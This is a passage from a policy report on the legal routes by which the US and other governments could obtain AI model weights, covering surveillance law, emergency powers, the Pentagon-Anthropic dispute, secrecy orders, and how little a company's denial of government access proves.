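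Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, said shortly before Section 702 lapsed that continued collection was "not a certainty" and predicted litigation, according to States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026). But in 2008, after a temporary forerunner of Section 702 had expired, the surveillance court held that directives issued before the expiry still bound the provider. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to comply. Banner and Backbone's newsletter item *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* relays his testimony from The Intercept.

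The argument in November was mainly about procedure. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, also wanted to act before the new Congress met in January. Himes expected a "very different 702" if they waited. Civil liberties groups opposed using the defence bill because it would deny members a separate vote on requiring a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications.

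Such a warrant would protect only US persons, so it would not help a company in Paris. Two other proposals before Congress matter more for model weights. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition of a provider, and a House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged.

Congress appears not to have decided on the renewal by early December. The anoni.net article of 4 December described it as undecided, though the article's latest information on the defence bill dates from 18 November. Negotiators were still working on that bill on 2 December, and leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

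If Section 702 ends in March, little would change for American companies' weights, which it barely reaches. A private foreign company would gain some protection, because the government would generally need an individual FISA order. To get one, it would have to show probable cause that the company was a foreign power or an agent of one.

### A safeguard that the public could not check

The surveillance court signed its latest opinion on Section 702 on 17 March 2026. Federal law gave the government 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify it or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. On 26 October two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff, wrote to Clayton and the Attorney General to complain that the government had done neither, and said the opinion documented "serious abuses". IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*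 describes the letter. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, sued for the opinion on 24 November.

The safeguard, in law since 2024, requires FBI staff to get approval, write down a justification and keep a record before they search the collected material for an American's communications. According to press reports, the court found that agencies had been using filters that narrowed a broad set of results down to one American's messages without those steps. The court treated this as a search and ordered the government to rebuild the filters, but approved another year of collection. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed.

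According to IBTimes UK, a government fact sheet of 25 March put the FBI's compliance rate when searching for Americans' messages at 98.9 per cent and left out what the court had found the week before. The FBI's count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But if staff did not log the filtered results as searches, neither the count nor the compliance rate would include them, a criticism made in Homeland Security News Wire's opinion piece *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* Officials could still have quoted both figures in good faith.

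The reports concern Americans' messages, not AI models, and they are second-hand, so the opinion may turn out milder or harsher than they suggest. The case matters to a foreign verifier because the United States had a statutory rule, a court to enforce it, regular audits and a legal deadline for publication, and the public still could not find out whether agencies had followed the rule. Senators, reporters and a lawsuit did reveal that there was a dispute. A foreign state told that American law bars US agencies from holding certain weights would be relying on the same institutions, with less standing to complain.

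### National security letters

A national security letter reaches much less than Section 702 does. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. 2709, lets the FBI director, or a designated senior official such as the head of a field office, demand toll and transactional records from a telephone or internet company. No judge approves the letter, but the official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. The company usually has to keep the demand secret.

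The FBI can use a national security letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls. The statute also refers to "electronic communication transactional records", and the FBI has at times tried to read that phrase as covering other internet data. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2008 that the FBI could demand only the four listed items. On any reading, the FBI cannot use the letter to get the content of messages, let alone the company's own files.

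The national security letter statute also applies to fewer kinds of recipients than Section 702. It covers providers of communication services and does not mention companies that only store or process data, so an AI company could dispute whether it is covered. Similar letters under other statutes reach bank and credit records.

National security letters could still help an agency find weights. If the FBI suspected that a foreign laboratory was keeping a model on rented American servers under a false company name, it might learn who held the associated email account by sending a letter to the email provider, and who paid the bills by sending one to the bank. The FBI would then need a different legal power to obtain the weights.

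### Ordinary FISA orders and business records

Individual FISA orders predate Section 702 and do not depend on it. Besides wiretaps, they can authorise secret physical searches, which would cover copying a drive. To get an order, the government must apply to the surveillance court without the target present, identify or describe the target, and submit sworn facts to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Landlords and custodians may have to help with a search.

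An American AI company would not normally be a foreign power or an agent of one, but one of its employees might be an agent. If the FBI suspected an engineer of spying, it could ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to search the engineer's home and devices. If the engineer had taken weights home, the FBI would end up with a copy. China's Counter-Espionage Law creates the same possibility. US law requires a judge's approval and restricts what the FBI may keep and share about US persons, but the company might never learn of the search.

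If a foreign state laboratory owns weights stored on American servers, an individual court order is a natural tool for reaching them. The Attorney General can authorise surveillance without a court order for up to a year, but only of communications that foreign powers alone use or property that they openly and exclusively control. This exception covers an embassy but not a commercial cloud.

FISA's business-records provision once came closest to covering weights. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain an order for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation. A hard drive is a tangible thing, so officials might have obtained one holding a model's weights if they had persuaded the court that the model was relevant. The power, which the government used for the phone-records programme, expired in March 2020 except for investigations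 that had already begun.

The law then returned to its wording before 2001, which covers only the records of transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, vehicle rental companies and physical storage facilities. The government must also give specific facts to show that the records concern a foreign power or its agent. Even if a lawyer successfully argued that a data centre is a physical storage facility, an order would not cover an American company's weights, because they are not records about a foreign power or its agent.

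Outside the United States, the agencies mostly work under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that requires no court approval to spy on foreigners. A foreign company that keeps its weights at home is exposed to this spying, which it would regard as theft. An American company with a copy of its weights in an overseas data centre had extra protection until June 2026, because Section 704 of FISA required a court order before agencies targeted a US person abroad. That section lapsed along with Section 702. The executive order still requires the Attorney General to find probable cause that the American target is an agent of a foreign power.

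US agencies have also bypassed FISA. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration collected communications without the court orders the law appeared to require, because it considered the procedures too burdensome. The public learned of this in 2005.

### Warrants and subpoenas

The US government can obtain an American company's weights more easily through ordinary criminal procedure than through any of its intelligence powers. A search warrant can cover any file that is likely to be evidence of a crime, whoever owns it. To get one, a federal agent has to show a judge probable cause and describe the place to search and the things to seize.

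In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets by uploading them to a personal cloud account. FBI agents had searched his home and his accounts. The files concerned chips and software, but if they had included the weights of a Google model, the government would have held a copy as evidence, presumably with Google's knowledge. The warrant would not have authorized investigators to pass the model to a military laboratory. A court can also order the government to protect trade secrets or return property.

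Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to demand documents and objects relevant to a criminal investigation without showing probable cause, though the company can ask a judge to cancel the demand if it is unreasonable. Weights might be relevant if prosecutors were examining whether a company had lied about a model's safety tests. A judge would probably look for an alternative to handing over the file. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers examined training data on computers that OpenAI controlled, and a similar arrangement could work for a model.

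To get foreign weights stored on an American cloud, prosecutors would go to the cloud company. The Stored Communications Act lets them demand customers' data with a warrant or, for some kinds of data, a subpoena (Congressional Research Service, 2011). The customer might not learn of the demand for some time, since a judge can order the provider not to disclose it.

These powers are tied to an investigation, so they are a poor way to acquire a model for regular use. A government that wanted to run an American company's model could buy access or negotiate for a copy, so it would have little reason to invent a criminal case.

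| Power | What it reaches | Who approves | Does it reach weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 (lapsed June 2026; collection continues to March 2027) | Communications and stored content of foreigners abroad, through US providers | Surveillance court approves yearly procedures; agencies choose targets | US company's own: very unlikely. Foreign company's on a US cloud: plausibly, if they count as foreign intelligence |
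| National security letter (18 U.S.C. 2709) | Customer's name, address, length of service and call billing records | Senior FBI official | No |
| Individual FISA order | Communications, premises and property of a foreign power or its agent | Surveillance court, for each target | US company's own: only indirectly, for example through a spy who has copied them. Foreign state laboratory's in the US: yes |
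| FISA business-records order | Records of carriers, lodgings, vehicle rental firms and physical storage facilities about a foreign power or its agent | Surveillance court | Very unlikely since March 2020 |
| Executive Order 12333 | Foreign intelligence collected mainly abroad | Executive branch; Attorney General for US persons | Foreign company's abroad: yes, by spying. US company's copy abroad: only if the Attorney General finds it is a foreign agent |
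| Search warrant | Evidence of a crime, including customers' files on a cloud | Judge, on probable cause | Yes, if they are evidence |
| Grand jury subpoena | Documents and objects relevant to a criminal investigation | Prosecutor; a judge if the company objects | Possibly, though a judge may prefer supervised inspection |

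## Emergency powers, contracts and pre-release testing

The simplest way for a government to obtain an AI model is to buy it. If the company refuses to sell or rejects the government's terms, some governments can compel it to comply. Officials can also ask for a model before its release to test it for dangers. Since 2024, US agencies have bought models and tested them before release, and in one case they threatened to compel a company.

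### What the Defense Production Act could demand

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. It has extended the Act many times, and the extension in force during the events described below ran to September 2026. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act's reach over an AI company depends on what the government demands.

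A government can most easily defend a demand for a service that a company already offers. It can make this demand through a priority order, which requires the company to serve the government before its other customers. Defence agencies regularly use such orders, including for software. An AI company that received one would keep the weights on its own machines.

The Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, found that presidents had otherwise barely used it since Korea, so its limits are largely untested.

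The government might use these powers to demand different contract terms, such as the removal of a company's prohibition on certain uses of its model. Officials could argue that the model's weights and abilities would stay the same and only the contract would change. The company could argue that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

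A demand that a company retrain a model to remove its refusals would be harder to defend, because it looks like an order for a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can order products that a company does not normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein also notes that a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though that case arose under a weaker statute.

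Whether officials could compel a company to hand over the weights themselves would also depend on whether it already supplies them. A company that sells access only through its own servers could object that it has never delivered the file to anyone. A company that already delivers models for classified government systems would have a weaker case, because officials would be ordering more of something they had already bought. The Act defines "materials" to include products and related technical information, and a weights file could plausibly count as either.

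The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. An administration that wanted to seize weights would probably have to describe the seizure as a compelled sale or an allocation. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the company might win compensation, but the government would still have the weights.

The Biden administration had used a different part of the Act, the power to gather information, in a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump later revoked. Companies had to report on their training runs and safety tests, and to say who possessed the weights of their most powerful models and how those weights were protected. The order did not require them to hand over the weights.

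Refusing a formal order under the Act can be a crime. Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, expects that a company would comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. A judge can do that within days, but the agency may already have a copy of the weights by then. The judge could forbid the agency to use the copy, but a foreign state could not confirm that the agency had deleted it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

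In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

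In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude endangered national security, while using the Act would imply that national security depended on it.

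Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do business with the company, though Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act by then. There is no public sign that it ever issued Anthropic an order under the act.

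The Pentagon formalised the designation in early March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and that the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover a supplier that insisted on contract terms. The evidence included an email in which a senior Pentagon official told Amodei, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

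The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, whatever the motive (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

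The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse argued from its past conduct that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

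When Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models, he meant permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Claude was already running on Pentagon systems, and the dispute was not about who held the weights.

The case does show that an American company can openly refuse its government, sue it and win at least in part, but the California court also found that the government's actions had threatened to cripple the company. One company's refusal should not reassure a foreign verifier much, because a government that wants a leading model needs only one willing supplier. OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work the day after Hegseth's announcement.

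### Copies supplied by agreement

The lawsuits also produced unusually detailed public evidence about what happens to a model after delivery. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon used its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government later abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

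The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role is limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, the company can't access, change or shut down the model, or read what users type. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's usage rules bind the Pentagon only by contract.

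This evidence helped Anthropic in court, but it would make the company a poor witness for a foreign verifier. A developer that can't see into a classified system could truthfully declare very little beyond what it had delivered. It doesn't know whether an agency has copied the weights, retrained the model or passed it to an ally.

Claude Gov goes beyond service access, because the developer can't log requests or cut off the user. In practice it is close to an installed copy. However, the Pentagon has used it through partner companies' platforms, so contractors may own some of the machines that hold the weights. The public record does not establish that officials have a transferable file, meaning one they can read, alter or pass on.

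To update the Pentagon's copy, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. A government that falls out with its supplier can therefore keep running an old model but will gradually fall behind. In March the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. If they have done so, Anthropic cannot check that every copy is gone.

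It is firmly documented that a copy of OpenAI's o3 was delivered by hand in briefcases and installed on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. No public evidence shows that this copy is a transferable file, or that the other two weapons laboratories sharing Venado have their own copies.

The evidence on the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos Preview is thinner. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 with an initiative to use it for defensive cybersecurity, and it gave government partners access. The California court cites news reports that the NSA had begun deploying it. Those reports document some kind of use, but they do not establish whether the agency runs the model on its own machines, though the secrecy of its work would make that a natural choice, let alone whether it can alter or share the weights.

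The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and whose leadership was telling the courts that the company could not be trusted. If the reports are right, the NSA was adopting a new Anthropic model at the same time. A foreign state should therefore be cautious about treating a ministry's public policy as evidence of what its intelligence agency does.

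### Testing before release

Governments also want to test models before their public release, to learn whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Testers can do much of this without the weights by studying a model's responses to questions and tasks, as Chinese officials do in their security assessments. With the weights, they could also retrain the model to remove its refusals and find out what a thief could do with it, or study its internal calculations for signs of hidden behaviour. A conscientious regulator may therefore have good reason to ask for the weights.

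The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests unreleased models under voluntary arrangements, and no statute lets it demand a model. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the institute's testers several versions of its systems, ranging from fully protected to unprotected. This is broad service access, and neither side has announced a transfer of weights. Britain is not Anthropic's host government, but a rival of the United States might still object that an American ally had used Anthropic's models without their safeguards.

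The US equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. A 2026 executive order also deals with early government access to frontier models. Executive orders direct federal agencies and can bind a private company only where Congress has given the president that power. "Access" can mean anything from an account on the company's servers to a copy of the weights, so a foreign verifier would also need to see the terms agreed with each company.

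Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to supply whatever the programme needed on request, which could include source code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

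The Department of Energy also owns Los Alamos and the other nuclear weapons laboratories. If the bill became law, a company submitting its weights for a safety test could be giving them to the department that maintains the country's warheads. The department might keep testing strictly separate from weapons work, but a rival state would have to rely on the department's assurance.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act falls between the voluntary arrangements and the Senate bill. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is obeying the Act, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission may request access through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 101, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3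 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that a copy of them is an "appropriate technical means" when a test requires retraining. A company could reply that testers can retrain the model on the company's servers. The company's reading seems better, because the article grants access for an evaluation and does not provide for keeping a copy. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and leaves national security to the member states, so it would be a strange way for an intelligence service to obtain weights.

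### How a government's copy can leak

When an agency obtains weights, by purchase or for testing, a foreign state has to consider how well that agency keeps its secrets. Two American intelligence agencies have lost some of their most sensitive software.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. In April 2017 it released a batch that included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May attackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The US government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

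In March 2017 WikiLeaks began releasing a large collection of CIA hacking tools and files, which it called Vault 7, that an insider had stolen. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024.

An internal CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden made public in 2020, estimated that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The larger figure is 17 times the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. RAND hopes that defenders would notice a transfer of several terabytes, which they could do only if they were monitoring for it. The review found that the CIA had no effective controls on removable drives and that staff shared administrator passwords. The agency learned of the theft when WikiLeaks published the files. The reviewers wrote that if a foreign state had taken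 the files without publishing them, the CIA might still not have known.

The comparison with model weights is imperfect because agencies use hacking tools against foreign computers, where an opponent may find them, while a weights file can stay on an isolated network. A classified network may also be better guarded than the company's own servers. However, Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, whereas no patch can disable a leaked model.

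### Why ordinary contracts would break the promise

If the United States and China promised to have no host access to their companies' models, the United States would be in breach immediately because of Claude Gov, o3 on Venado and civil servants' chatbot accounts. China would be in breach as soon as a ministry downloaded one of DeepSeek's published models.

A promise to hold no copies of the weights would permit subscriptions but prohibit the arrangement at Los Alamos, so the United States would have to remove a model it already uses for weapons research. It would also be unclear whether contractors count as part of the government. A private company, Triad National Security, runs Los Alamos under contract, and other contractors help supply Claude to the Pentagon. American lawyers could argue that no government agency held the weights, even while government work depended on copies held by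 contractors.

Limiting the promise to unreleased models would leave most existing contracts unaffected and cover the models that intelligence agencies most want. But it would interfere with safety testing if testers needed the weights.

The most practical wording would probably allow copies that a government declares and prohibit all others. Each state could then keep its contracts and list the model, place and purpose of each copy. A rival would learn something useful from the list, but it would not help much with hidden copies. Weights found on an undeclared government machine would be a clear violation. An agency could avoid that risk by making its secret copy at the declared site, where officials could explain why the file and staff who know how to run it were there.

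## Secrecy orders and the value of a denial

A foreign state that suspects a government holds an undeclared copy of an AI company's model weights can ask the company. The company will almost certainly say no, but its denial is weak evidence because several governments can forbid a company that has handed over its weights from admitting it. They can do this with a *secrecy order*, a legal ban on revealing that the government has made a demand.

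### Who has to keep quiet, and for how long

The FBI can use national security letters to obtain only customer records, but American law on keeping the letters secret is fairly detailed. A senior FBI official can attach a secrecy order by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may still tell its lawyers and the staff who need to know. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not describe it fully until late 2015. Under rules that followed a 2015 reform, the FBI reconsiders an order three years after the investigation began and again when the investigation closes. A company that objects can make the FBI justify the order to a judge.

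Section 702 requires a provider to protect the secrecy of the collection and to keep its records of the matter under security rules that officials approve. The government normally classifies the directive, and the statute sets no date for lifting the secrecy.

American companies may publish rough totals of the national security demands they receive, using one of four formats from the 2015 reform. In the format with the narrowest bands, companies combine every kind of demand over a whole year and report the total in bands of 100, starting at 0–99. A company that received one demand therefore reports the same range as a company that received 99.

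Chinese law has no similar provision for published totals and no clear way to ask a judge to lift the secrecy. The National Intelligence Law requires everyone to protect intelligence secrets, and the Criminal Law punishes giving state secrets to foreigners. An executive who told a foreign inspector about a classified demand for weights could face that charge. The penalty can be life imprisonment in especially serious cases, or death if the harm is particularly grave. The State Secrets Law normally limits secrecy to 30 years for the highest class and 10 for the lowest, but officials can extend it.

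Under British law, a minister can give a company a *technical capability notice*, which can require it to change its service so that the authorities can obtain customers' data. Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the minister to consult the company before giving a notice. It then bars the company and anyone who works for it from disclosing the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews or extends it, but the section sets no end date for the ban on disclosure. The government enforces the ban by seeking a civil injunction, which for some kinds of notice it can do even against people outside the United Kingdom.

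Three disputes show how such secrecy works in practice. All of them concern customers' data, not AI models.

### Yahoo's lawsuit, 2007 to 2014

In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers, to hand over foreign customers' communications under the temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo refused and challenged the orders as unconstitutional in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It lost there in 2008 and again on appeal. During the case, the government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day, as Feeney (2014) reported from the court papers.

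The public knew nothing about the case until January 2009, when the appeal court published a censored opinion that did not name the company. The *New York Times* identified Yahoo in June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA. Yahoo then asked the court to unseal the records, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo reveals it faced $250,000 per day fines from the US* (2014), and it released about 1,500 pages in September 2014, some seven years after the dispute began. Even then, parts of the file remained sealed. Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014) quotes a statement by Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, that those parts were "unknown even to our team".

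Yahoo worded its public statements carefully while it was bound to secrecy. In June 2013 Bell wrote that the company had not joined any programme in which it volunteered users' data to the government. This was accurate because a court had compelled Yahoo to provide data, but a reader who took the statement as a general denial would have been wrong.

Yahoo resisted and lost, and the government used that victory to press other companies to comply, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Intercept (2014). A company that gives in without a lawsuit leaves no court file to unseal later, so the known cases probably overstate how often companies fight and how often the public finds out.

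### Lavabit's closure, 2013

Lavabit was a small American email service that offered strong encryption, and Snowden was one of its 410,000 customers. In June 2013 the FBI obtained court orders for data showing whom one customer was corresponding with. When Lavabit's founder, Ladar Levison, resisted, a judge issued a warrant in July for the site's private encryption keys. Anyone who held them could have read every customer's traffic, not just that of the person under investigation.

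Levison first handed over the keys as a printout in type so small that the FBI called it illegible. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did after two days. On 8 August he closed the company and posted a message saying he wished he could legally explain why. Before the court unsealed the first documents, he said of any pending case, "I have to pretend it doesn't exist" (WNYC, *Lavabit Founder Talks about Snowden While Under a Gag Order*, 2013).

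Documents that the court unsealed in early October 2013 revealed the demand for the keys, about four months after it was made, but not the customer's name. The public learned the name only in March 2016, nearly three years after the demand, when the government failed to black it out in a released file, as Common Dreams (2016) reported. Levison still could not confirm it. The judge lifted the secrecy orders that June, on Levison's fifth attempt, according to Lavabit (2016).

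Levison's appeal did not settle whether a court may demand such keys. The appeal court upheld the fines because he had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court (Homan and Kincaid, 2013, *United States v. Lavabit*).

The case shows that a company under a secrecy order can still send a signal if its owner is willing to destroy the business. A large AI company with shareholders and employees would be much less likely to do that. If Levison had supplied the keys and stayed open, his customers would have had no reason to suspect anything.

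### Apple and the British notice, 2025 to the present

Apple offers an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, that encrypts a customer's cloud storage so that Apple can't read it. In January 2025 Britain's Home Secretary gave Apple a technical capability notice that would have required access to such data worldwide. The *Washington Post* revealed the notice on 7 February, citing anonymous sources, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *U.K. orders Apple to let it spy on users’ encrypted accounts* (2025). Apple declined to comment, and the Home Office said that it never confirmed or denied such notices.

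Apple withdrew the feature from Britain later that month without explaining why. As The Record pointed out, if the notice was the reason, the law prohibited Apple from saying so.

Apple also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Office asked the judges to hold the hearing without announcing it. They refused, and in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) they allowed publication of the parties' names and the subject of the case, but took no position on whether the press reports were true.

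In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order the month before, this time covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case that month because of a "change in circumstances", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

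Britain's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in February 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that freedom-of-information law entitled the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny holding information about the notice.

On 19 November 2026, more than 21 months after the first report, the tribunal ended that silence by publicly confirming that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would harm national security. Its evidence, as summarised in the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), was that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice. The judges instead inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc,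 2026) reports that the Home Office said leak inquiries had found no source, but gave the tribunal no details of them.

The ruling did not cancel the notice or decide whether it was lawful. The notice's contents remain secret for now, and Apple's British customers still can't use Advanced Data Protection. Both sides expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can hear two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public, including whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom.

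The case also shows that a government can choose which foreign audience a company may brief about a secret order. Gabbard wrote in February 2025 that she had not known of the matter before the press reports, although the *Post* had reported that senior officials in the previous administration were following it. Two American legislators later told the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but not Congress, in a letter quoted in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). A rival state would hear from the company only what the host government allowed.

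### Copying that the company does not know about

A company can also deny host access in good faith and be wrong. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, from documents leaked by Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were copying data from the private cables that Google and Yahoo used to link their own data centres. Under the programme, called MUSCULAR, the agencies tapped the cables outside the United States with help from a telecoms company that the *Post* did not name. According to an NSA document dated January 2013, there were more than 181 million new records in the previous 30 days, so the programme had been running for at least nine months before the public learned of it.

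Both companies said they had not given the agencies access, and there is no sign that they were lying. Google's chief legal officer said the company was outraged. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded that the agency had no access to the companies' servers, but the report was about cables.

An AI company that serves customers from several data centres has to send its weights between them. Google and Yahoo encrypted their internal links after the reports, and a careful AI developer would do the same. An agency that tapped the cable would then also need the key. It might steal the key or get a court to order the company to hand it over, as the FBI did with Lavabit.

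MUSCULAR is the hardest kind of case for a foreign verifier. The company's managers never received an order, so interviewing its staff would not help even if everyone told the truth.

### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence. The revision depends on how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with if it were false.

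Suppose a foreign state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the host government has a company's weights. Picture 1,000 such situations, 300 with access and 700 without. The company denies access in all 700 of the innocent cases. In the other 300, assume that it still denies access 98 per cent of the time, because it is under a secrecy order, wants to help its government or does not know. The remaining 2 per cent covers companies that refuse to answer, confess, or close as Lavabit did. That gives 294 false denials and 700 true ones:

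P(access | denial) = 294 / (294 + 700) = 29.6%

The denial lowered the state's suspicion by less than half a percentage point. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the claim that the host has no access, the denial has a ratio of 1 divided by 0.98, or about 1.02. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless. The British policy of neither confirming nor denying is meant to keep the ratio at exactly 1 by giving the same answer in every case.

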